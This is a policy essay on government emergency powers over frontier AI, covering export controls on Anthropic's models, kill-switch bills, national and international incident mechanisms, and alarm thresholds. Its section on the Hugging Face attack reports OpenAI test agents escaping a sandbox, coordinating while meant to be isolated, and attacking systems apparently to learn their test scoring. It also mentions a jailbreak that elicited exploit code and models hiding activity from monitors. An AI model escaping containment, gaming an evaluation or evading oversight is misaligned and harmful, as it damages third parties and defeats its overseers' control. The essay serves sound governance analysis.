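In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force a frontier model offline without declaring an emergency. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

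A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. The researchers had found a way to get past the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. That result is striking if it holds, but Anthropic has the most to lose, and the government has not published its own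 evidence.

Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

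It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. But he pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export law had not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet, which is why the House had passed a bill in January to extend it.

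Once Bloomberg published the letter, its legal basis looked weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if it amounts to a "release". A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The government's best reply is that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. Yet the same regulations do not treat handing over a finished program as a release, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct its source code. The Review's argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech,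 an American legal technology company, sued over the order in June, and the company dropped the case once access returned.

The episode shows that the US government can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. It also shows that such an order is poorly suited to the danger. The order restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept running both, and the company could have kept training their successor. A similar order would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July, because a company's American staff can run agents without giving any foreigner access.

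The government may not need to send many such letters. On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, having delayed the full launch at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", he wrote in a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. European lawmakers concluded from the affair that a foreign government could shut off software their own countries used.

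### The AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic had objected to the order while accepting that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute. On 23 July, days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Congressman Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican in the House, proposed something close to that in the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill, which would let the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence, make a company slow or shut down an AI system that might cause a catastrophe.

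Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* gives the fullest account of the bill. The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to keep the technical means to cut off users, reduce computing power, disable particular abilities or stop the model altogether. The secretary could act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be unintended AI conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. It could also be certain behaviour that harms nobody, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding activity from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights.

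The secretary would have to respond in proportion to the danger, starting with milder measures where those would be enough. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve its records and then submit to audits or inspections. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, which took the figure from The Wall Street Journal.

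These triggers are better than a general test of disruption because they require AI conduct, so the router in Arkansas would not have set them off. But they are still broad. Developers already find models concealing things during safety tests, and if such findings count, a secretary who wanted a pretext could usually find one soon. The rule on proportion would then be the main restraint. The revenue condition, however, makes the bill too narrow. On Anadolu's description, it would exclude a model that a company is still testing and has not yet sold, however dangerous the model was.

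The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, might fill that gap. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". In mid-September both bills were still under consideration, and the House had a week of work left before its midterm election break. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January dies and has to be reintroduced.

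### Britain and Australia

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is strong enough to let British ministers close a data centre in an emergency. They can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including allowing property to be taken or destroyed. The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to communications, money, energy and health services. Ministers must also conclude that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse within seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. During COVID-19, the government relied on public health law and a new Act instead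 of these powers.

To use the Act against an AI system, the government would have to draft rules in the middle of the crisis, for data centres that might have no way to isolate one customer's model. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to solve this in advance with an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" from an AI system to lives, essential services or national security. The secretary of state could then shut down the system or the data centre hosting it. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and rehearse using it. After a shutdown, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting. Ministers would give as much notice as they could, so that an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court.

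That court challenge is a safeguard Anthropic did not have time to use in June. It would help least in the fastest emergencies, when "as much notice as possible" might mean none. Eleven MPs from both main parties and the campaign group Control AI supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, took up the idea in the House of Lords. Peers can amend a bill, but a government with a large Commons majority can reverse their changes, so the proposal needs ministers to change their minds.

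Australia has gone further for cyber attacks. In 2021 its parliament gave the government last-resort powers over critical infrastructure, including data storage and processing. They apply when a serious cyber incident has happened or is imminent, it threatens the country's stability, defence or security, and no other law offers an effective response. The home affairs minister can authorise officials to demand information or to direct a company to act. If the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, can enter the company's systems and respond itself, provided the prime minister and the defence minister agree. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, and parliament exempted these decisions from the ordinary statutory route of judicial review.

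The American and British proposals would leave the company to shut down its own system, which is a problem if its staff have lost control of it or don't want to obey. In Australia, government engineers could take over, though it's doubtful how well they would manage an unfamiliar frontier model during an attack. Australia's 2021 law also applies to AI only when it causes or threatens a cyber incident. Andrew Gee, an independent Australian MP, introduced an AI bill in September 2026, but private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

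### China's four phases

China plans for AI emergencies within a general system that also covers floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Officials give each event one of four severity grades, and the grade determines which level of government takes charge. In February 2025 the authorities added AI safety risks to the national emergency plan. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response for AI. The national committee on cybersecurity standards has also worked on guidance for generative AI companies.

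The plan assigns tasks in advance, which neither the US nor the UK government has done for AI. But it gives little detail on what would count as an AI emergency, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the agencies have practised for one.

Chinese regulators rarely need an emergency to stop a company. Rules from 2023 let them order a generative AI provider to suspend its service, and the government can restrict network communications in an area after a major security incident. The 2023 rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude companies' internal research, so on paper they have the same gap as the American bill. In practice, few Chinese executives would refuse a Communist Party instruction just because no regulation covered it.

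### How soon a government would know

Officials can't use any of these powers in response to an incident that nobody has reported. Three sets of rules now set deadlines for frontier developers to report incidents.

| Rule | What the developer must report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
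| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU Code is voluntary, but it spells out a binding duty in the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents without undue delay. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce that duty, and it can also have a model withdrawn from the European market. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws that impose fines for violations.

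Two days may be reasonable for a considered report, but it's a long time in an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about that long. China's general rules on cyber incidents give operators of critical networks only one hour to report a serious one. The American and European deadlines also have the same weakness as the health regulations, because they run from when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI learned late.

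The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore go unreported unless it fit the deception category. The EU Code would plainly cover it as a cybersecurity breach. None of the three requires the developer or the authority to warn other countries.

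### One model, three countries

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas and runs a copy in a rented data centre outside London. Its agents malfunction and begin disabling hospital systems in Kenya.

| Power | Could it reach the London servers? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, through the American company | They restrict transfers and foreign users; American staff could keep the model running |
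| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, since the order goes to the developer | Still a bill |
| IEEPA | Doubtful | The threat must come mainly from outside the United States |
| Defense Production Act | No | It can compel production and reports but has no general power to stop work |
| Civil Contingencies Act | Yes | The emergency must threaten serious damage in the United Kingdom or to its security |
| Sobel amendment | Yes | No government support; its aim is to protect Britain |
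| Kenyan emergency law | No | Kenya can block traffic and disconnect its own hospitals, but cannot command a company or a data centre abroad |

If AI agents running on servers in Britain caused an emergency in Kenya, a British minister who wanted to help would have difficulty using the strongest power in British law, because it protects people in Britain. The Australian law would raise the same difficulty if the servers were in Sydney. British police could try to seize the machines under ordinary criminal law, but the Computer Misuse Act punishes people who knowingly break into computers, and there may be no such person if the agents acted on their own.

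The quickest response would be to phone the developer, which would very likely switch the model off once it understood what was happening. The US government could also press it to do so. This works if the company cooperates and still controls the model, and if Kenyan officials know which company to call. They might see only an attack from rented servers, with no evidence of whose model was behind it.

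No order in the table works well once a model's weights have spread. A data centre can delete its copy, but other copies will keep running, and a developer that published the weights cannot shut them down. Governments would have to find each machine running the model and act under the law of the country it is in.

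## The case for an agreed AI emergency mechanism

If hospital computers in Kenya began to fail, officials would probably suspect a bad software update or a criminal gang long before they suspected AI agents in a London data centre. People who want an agreed emergency mechanism expect a cross-border AI crisis to look at first like an ordinary outage or break-in, and they expect proof of AI's role to come late, if at all. Governments that have not settled beforehand who declares an emergency, whom to tell and who acts will spend the first hours working that out. Audrey Tang (2026), a former digital minister of Taiwan, argued in February that once AI agents act on their own, response "cannot depend on heroic improvisation".

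Supporters of this approach ask less of governments than the other camps do. A state could join without taking a position on how likely a catastrophe is or whether anyone should build superintelligence, much as states with different health systems all report outbreaks to the WHO. The mechanism would also fill a gap in recent legislation. The Progressive (2026) observed in April that the California and New York laws on frontier AI cover ongoing oversight but give no instructions for a crisis.

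### Truby's playbook

Jon Truby, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI law and sustainability at the National University of Singapore, has argued for an agreed AI emergency mechanism in two essays for TIME. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, he defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, arising from the development, use or malfunction of AI, that risks severe harm across borders and is too much for any one country to handle. Governments could act under this definition even if they only suspected that AI was involved, or if AI was one of several plausible causes. He expects that most incidents will not meet the definition.

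Truby proposes that governments agree on a severity scale and a common set of triggers, including criteria for how credible a suspicion of AI involvement must be. They would name a global coordinator who could convene technical experts, police and disaster specialists at short notice. Countries and companies would connect their reporting systems so that they could share essential information within minutes. Because false messages might flood people's phones during a crisis, officials would keep authenticated analogue channels such as radio and register trusted senders in advance. They would also keep a list of containment measures, such as slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Each country would name a contact point available at all hours, check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and rehearse with other countries.

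He wants the UN to run this system, partly because the UN would include countries with little AI expertise of their own. He also thinks a UN-run system would restrain governments, since emergency powers over networks that billions of people use must be lawful, proportionate and open to review. He leaves open which UN official would coordinate it. That may be the hardest question to settle, because states refused in 2024 to let the Secretary-General convene an Emergency Platform on his own authority.

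Truby's most contestable claim is that governments already have the legal tools and need only agree how and when to use them. Besides the health and nuclear regimes, he points to telecommunications agreements and cybercrime conventions. The Tampere Convention of 1998 lowers the legal barriers to bringing satellite equipment into a disaster area, and the Budapest Convention of 2001 requires each party to staff a contact point around the clock so that police forces can help one another quickly. These are good models, but a duty to report smallpox does not cover a runaway AI agent, and the police contact points exist for criminal investigations. China has never joined the Budapest Convention, so its network does not connect the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

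General international law gives Truby's argument somewhat more support. According to the Centre for International Law, NUS, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, his second essay relies on due diligence and the prevention of transboundary harm. Under these principles, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously damage other states. The International Court of Justice applied a version of this in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about a minefield in the Corfu Channel. A government that knew an AI agent was attacking foreign hospitals from its territory would arguably have the same duty to warn today, even without a new treaty. However, the court's reasoning depended on what Albania must have known, and the principle sets no deadline for a warning and gives nobody the authority to declare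 an emergency. Truby is therefore right that drafters could build on existing law, but states would still have to consent to new duties.

### Preparing without a forecast

An alarm is useful only if governments can respond to it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work out what governments would need to be able to do, without first predicting which crisis will come.

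Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones at the top. This can fail, as it did in Britain, where an influenza pandemic headed the national risk register from 2008 to 2020 and the resulting plans did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Forecasts about AI are even less reliable, so Mengesha and colleagues borrow a method from defence planning and build a library of just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To keep current fears from shaping the library, they sort each class by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for scenarios that fit each of the eight combinations. Without such a check, scenarios can cluster around one threat, as in an earlier American exercise where 12 of the 15 planning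 scenarios concerned terrorism.

They then list 65 government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, a rater decides whether a capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater also scores each capability's effectiveness and side effects on a three-point scale.

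The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats its results as illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every priority-setting rule it tried. If that holds up with more raters, a government could start building these capabilities before it resolves its disagreements about risk. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model passed in 32 percent, the highest score. Coordination seems to help in almost every scenario but rarely to change the course of a crisis.

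Loss-of-control scenarios were the hardest to improvise for. By the paper's measure, the gap between what they required and what a government could field at short notice was 62 percent, compared with 36 percent for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 of the 12 might be little better off than one with none.

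These numbers come from one small team's judgements, and a larger panel could easily change them. The method covers what a government should have ready, but deliberately leaves out the triggers for using it. Still, following its practical advice takes few resources. Governments should name a lead agency for each class of crisis now, and check which working relationships they already have with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators.

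### A joint response that could stop research

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a stronger joint response than Truby does. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University for the conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They found no international mechanism that states could activate quickly to halt dangerous research or block a malicious deployment. They proposed that states which identify a potentially catastrophic risk should jointly suspend the research, restrict the flow of money and technology, or stop the deployment.

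The level of discussion would rise with the danger. Technical experts would handle manageable risks, specialised international bodies would join in when a risk affected their sector, and national representatives or senior leaders would take over when a risk threatened whole systems. The UN's scientific panel on AI would identify and classify risks and give early warning. In the longer run, the report envisages a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, built on the UN's existing office for digital technologies. The platform could gradually gain binding force through conventions.

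This design does not settle the central questions of who decides that a risk is catastrophic, how quickly, and what happens if the country hosting the research refuses to stop it. A General Assembly mandate would give the platform legitimacy but no power to close a laboratory. Still, the proposed measures are striking from a group whose contributors include people at Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, although their participation does not commit their employers or the Chinese government.

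### From notice to expiry

Neither Truby nor the World Internet Conference describes a mechanism from start to finish. Combining their ideas with the health and nuclear regimes gives something like the following procedure, with illustrative time limits.

The mechanism would begin with a developer notifying its national contact point within hours of learning that it had lost control of a system, that someone had stolen a frontier model's weights, or that a model had helped someone work towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose that these events trigger a notice without proof of harm, just as a single case of smallpox must be reported under the International Health Regulations. They think such a trigger is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm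 is likely, and no one party can see both the danger and its results. A developer may know that its weights were stolen but can't see what the thief does with them. Victims and cloud companies see the damage without knowing its cause, so they should also be able to report on suspicion alone. The contact point would pass each notice to an international coordinator and to any country at risk.

A small standing group of engineers and incident responders would assess the notice within a day. It could question any frontier developer and expect a first reply within 24 hours, as the WHO can with governments. The group would choose among the three outcomes that Gomez and colleagues use: discard the report, issue an alert that shares information and offers help, or escalate to international coordination. It would also check whether the incident had the same cause as earlier ones, since several minor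 incidents can together amount to a serious one. EU rules already require financial firms to add up related computer failures this way.

Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten documented cases. They escalated five, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, and issued alerts for two. They discarded three, including an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Truby's rule on suspected causes might have kept that case open.

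If the experts recommended escalation, one named official would decide whether to declare an emergency, using a test like Truby's. The decision would be left to one person, who can make it in an hour, because a council with vetoes might never decide. The official would consult the government of the country where the system was running but would not need its consent, and would publish the experts' advice and the reasons for the decision.

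A declaration would then activate commitments that states had already made, perhaps in the pre-drafted agreements that Chatham House recommends keeping for a crisis. The host country would use its own law to make the developer or data centre isolate the system and preserve its logs. Other states would search for copies, share technical details of the attack and move vital services to manual control. States would try milder measures before any halt to training. This stage is the weakest because few governments yet have a suitable law.

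The declaration would lapse after, say, 14 days unless the official found again that the test was met. Afterwards the expert group would publish the cause of the emergency. Developers that reported promptly should have some protection from having their reports used against them, as in aviation, where investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. The protection could not cover recklessness, or companies would report to escape liability.

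### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was evaluating several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them away from other people's systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) says the company had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. The agents escaped, combined several software flaws and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR believes the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test scored them.

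| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal in Australia |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 29 July | Reuters reports another victim, a customer of the company Modal |
| 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records |
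| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their findings |
| September | The Australian government learns of the June breach |
| 25 September | OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity |

A duty on OpenAI to notify would not have stopped the attack, which ended a week before the company realised its own agents were responsible. OpenAI dates that discovery to 20 July in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so even a one-hour deadline would not have started until then.

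The mechanism could have helped in the four days before that. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that someone had broken in, while OpenAI held the evidence of who it was. Nobody was responsible for connecting this information. A coordinator who could send the technical details to every frontier developer and require an answer within 24 hours might have found the source on 17 July. A three-day delay could matter a great deal when nobody has yet contained the agents.

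Other victims would have gained more from an alert. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* describes a wider review in which OpenAI found models bypassing access controls and using exposed login details. Governments, universities and public agencies ran some of the affected websites. With an alert in late July, every national contact point would have known what to look for up to two months before some of these organisations heard from OpenAI. Truby's prediction held even at OpenAI, which built the agents. The company admitted that it had first treated the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem, and only later understood that its models had resorted to unapproved strategies to solve hard tasks.

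A duty to preserve evidence would also have applied from the first notice. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the attorneys general wanted records that included notes an agent had left itself on escaping its controls. Their demand came 15 days after OpenAI identified its agents.

Under Truby's definition, the attack would probably not have justified declaring an emergency. The attacker and the main victim were both American companies, and OpenAI could contain its agents once it recognised them, so the event did not exceed one country's capacity. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the developer's loss of control would have been enough to place the attack at the highest level. Drafters need to resolve this disagreement because it concerns the best-known AI incident of the year. An alert seems better than an emergency declaration, since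 it would have given the same people the same information, and on 16 July nobody had evidence to justify anything stronger.

OpenAI disclosed the attack to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. One reason, according to Gomez and colleagues, is that the Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires harm to have occurred. If OpenAI had caught its agents before they left the sandbox, its report would have been a more useful warning, but the law might not have required it.

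### The Medicare breach

The portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June, but the government did not learn of the breach until September. Until then, Australia's powers to intervene in cyber incidents were of no use because ministers did not know about the breach.

The effect of a duty to notify would have depended on when OpenAI knew about the intrusion. If its staff noticed it in June, a 24-hour rule would have given Australia about three more months to secure the portal and find out whether anyone's records were exposed. Other governments and OpenAI's own management would also have learned of the intrusion weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the company found the breach only while searching old logs after July, the duty would have begun then and given Australia a few extra weeks at most. The rule would have made no difference if OpenAI told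 Australia as soon as it knew.

The breach therefore supports a duty to search for incidents more strongly than a duty to report them. Developers would have to keep full records of what their agents do online and search them promptly whenever one incident suggests there may be others. The attack on Hugging Face would then have prompted a search in July for other incidents with the same cause. Australia would still have lost a month, and the search would have come too late to warn Hugging Face.

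### How often the alarm would be wrong

If anyone can report on suspicion, most reports will turn out to be nothing serious. Because real emergencies will be rare among them, even a good test may flag more false alarms than real emergencies.

When true emergencies are rare, even a fairly accurate test can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 incidents are true emergencies. A test that catches 90 percent of them raises nine correct alarms and misses one emergency. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990 incidents, it adds about 50 false alarms, so about 15 percent of all its alarms are right. With one true emergency in 1,000 incidents, that share falls below 2 percent. In general, the share of alarms that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of incidents that are true emergencies, *s* is the share of those that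 the test catches, and *f* is the share of other incidents that it wrongly flags.

The actual number of incidents could be far higher. The World Internet Conference cites a count, based on OECD data, of about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. At the 2024 level, wrongly flagging 5 percent of incidents would mean more than one false alarm a day.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are right much more than catching the last emergency does. If the test in the illustration caught all ten emergencies, only about 17 percent of its alarms would be right. If it still caught nine but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the non-emergencies, nearly half would be. Expert review also helps. Suppose experts examine the 59 alarms with the same accuracy as the original test, and their mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes. They would confirm about eight of the nine true emergencies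 and only two or three of the false alarms, so more than three-quarters of the declarations would be right. But the procedure would miss two emergencies in ten instead of one. The real gain would also be smaller, because the experts would often be looking at the same misleading evidence that produced the test's errors.

Whether 15 percent is good enough depends on what the alarm sets off. At that rate, acting on every alarm is worthwhile if the benefit in a true emergency is more than five and a half times the harm of acting on a false one. Phoning a developer easily meets that standard, since even 50 unnecessary calls would do little harm. Closing data centres unnecessarily that many times would end the mechanism. It makes sense to set a low bar for notices, a higher one for alerts and a much higher one for anything that stops people's work. Under those thresholds, the router failure in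 Arkansas on 13 November would have led to questions to AI developers but no declaration.

### Vagueness, fatigue and speed

Critics object that nobody can define an AI emergency precisely enough to attach legal consequences to it. Truby's definition relies on words like "extraordinary" and "severe", but so do the health regulations, which work tolerably well because national officials start from four yes-or-no questions. Existing AI laws are a worse guide. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's Act treats breaches of the laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents, but a developer would struggle to recognise one in its data. California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, are clear but would miss a breach that caused real psychological harm to 10,000 people. EU rules for financial firms are more practical, with thresholds such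 as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

Numbers like these can define triggers for harm that has already happened. Triggers that require no harm are harder to define, because "loss of control" could describe one agent ignoring an instruction or 700 agents attacking a company. A workable definition would have to use something engineers can observe, such as an agent entering systems its developer had not authorised it to use.

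Slow, widespread harms don't fit an emergency trigger. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A harm like this crosses borders every day, so it would keep the trigger permanently on. Gomez and colleagues would set a baseline and react to abnormal increases. Regulators should probably do that, but an emergency mechanism could leave chronic harms to ordinary law.

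Alarms also become less effective the more they are used. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms. Yet roughly seven in ten US tornado warnings are false, and forecasters keep issuing them because the rest save lives. Most AI alerts would go to officials, who can learn what each level means, and would do little to weaken the public's response to later warnings. Declarations are public, so they would have to be much rarer. Publishing the outcome of every alarm would let outsiders judge whether the threshold was set correctly.

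Speed is a more serious difficulty. If people lost control of an AI system within minutes, officials would have no time to declare an emergency. Tang compares the pace of AI incidents to the flash crash of May 2010, when US markets plunged and recovered in minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract helped to stop that fall. Developers and cloud companies could install a similar safeguard to cut an agent's network access as soon as it reached outside its permitted systems. Officials would then declare an emergency to coordinate the response to whatever the cut-off had not solved. But a capable system might get round the cut-off, as OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox.

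Truby's second essay is about what to do if containment has already failed. He wants shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with a superintelligent system, and he considers who could legitimately speak for humanity. It is hard to say what such a channel would achieve against a system that could outthink everyone using it, which is a good reason to want rules that apply before anyone builds such a system. The incidents of 2026 unfolded over days, though, which would have left time for an alert.

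## The case for an international body with common rules for frontier AI

An emergency mechanism applies only after something has gone wrong. Supporters of a standing international body think frontier AI also needs rules that apply beforehand, and that governments acting separately cannot supply them. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Their agency would maintain a common base of evidence, support shared standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build their own regulators, and give states a place to exchange information about dangerous models, but it would not license every model.

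Other supporters want a stronger body, with inspectors and binding limits. The usual arguments for an international body support different versions of it, so the version that is justified depends on which arguments are sound.

### Harm crosses borders

Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, backed international oversight in September. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he wrote that effective safeguards will need international cooperation because the risks of AI cross borders. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is an example, since Australia had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents.

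Governments can deal with some cross-border harm on their own. Those with large markets can set conditions for foreign companies that sell there, as the European Union does with its AI Act, and companies sometimes find it easier to follow the strictest rule everywhere. These conditions are much less effective at controlling what a developer does before it sells anything. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, came out of an internal test.

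The argument therefore works well for rules on training, testing and internal use, but less well for harms that arise where people use AI. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that risks arise wherever someone deploys AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. A hospital that has bought a poor diagnostic tool needs a competent national regulator much more than a global agency.

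### When competition punishes the careful

In September, Guterres said that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The worry is that a country that requires its developers to be careful will fall behind one that doesn't, so neither will require it.

Suppose two countries each host a leading developer. Each government can either be careful, making its developer finish safety tests before going further, or rush. A country that rushes while the other is careful gains a lead worth 2, and the careful country loses 2. Each decision to rush also causes an expected harm of 1 to each country, since a runaway system could damage either. The numbers are invented. Country A's result comes first in each cell.

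| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A rushes | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B is careful, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets −2 by rushing and −3 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get −2 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A binding rule solves it if the penalty for rushing is greater than 1. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be greater than 2.

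The result depends on how dangerous rushing is. If each decision to rush does harm *h* to each country, a country facing a careful rival gets 2 − *h* by rushing and 0 by being careful. Facing a rival that rushes, it gets −2*h* by rushing and −2 − *h* by being careful. In both cases, rushing is better only if *h* is less than 2. If *h* is zero, rushing harms nobody, so the rule protects nobody. If *h* is above 2, a government that understands the danger will be careful whatever its rival does, even without a treaty.

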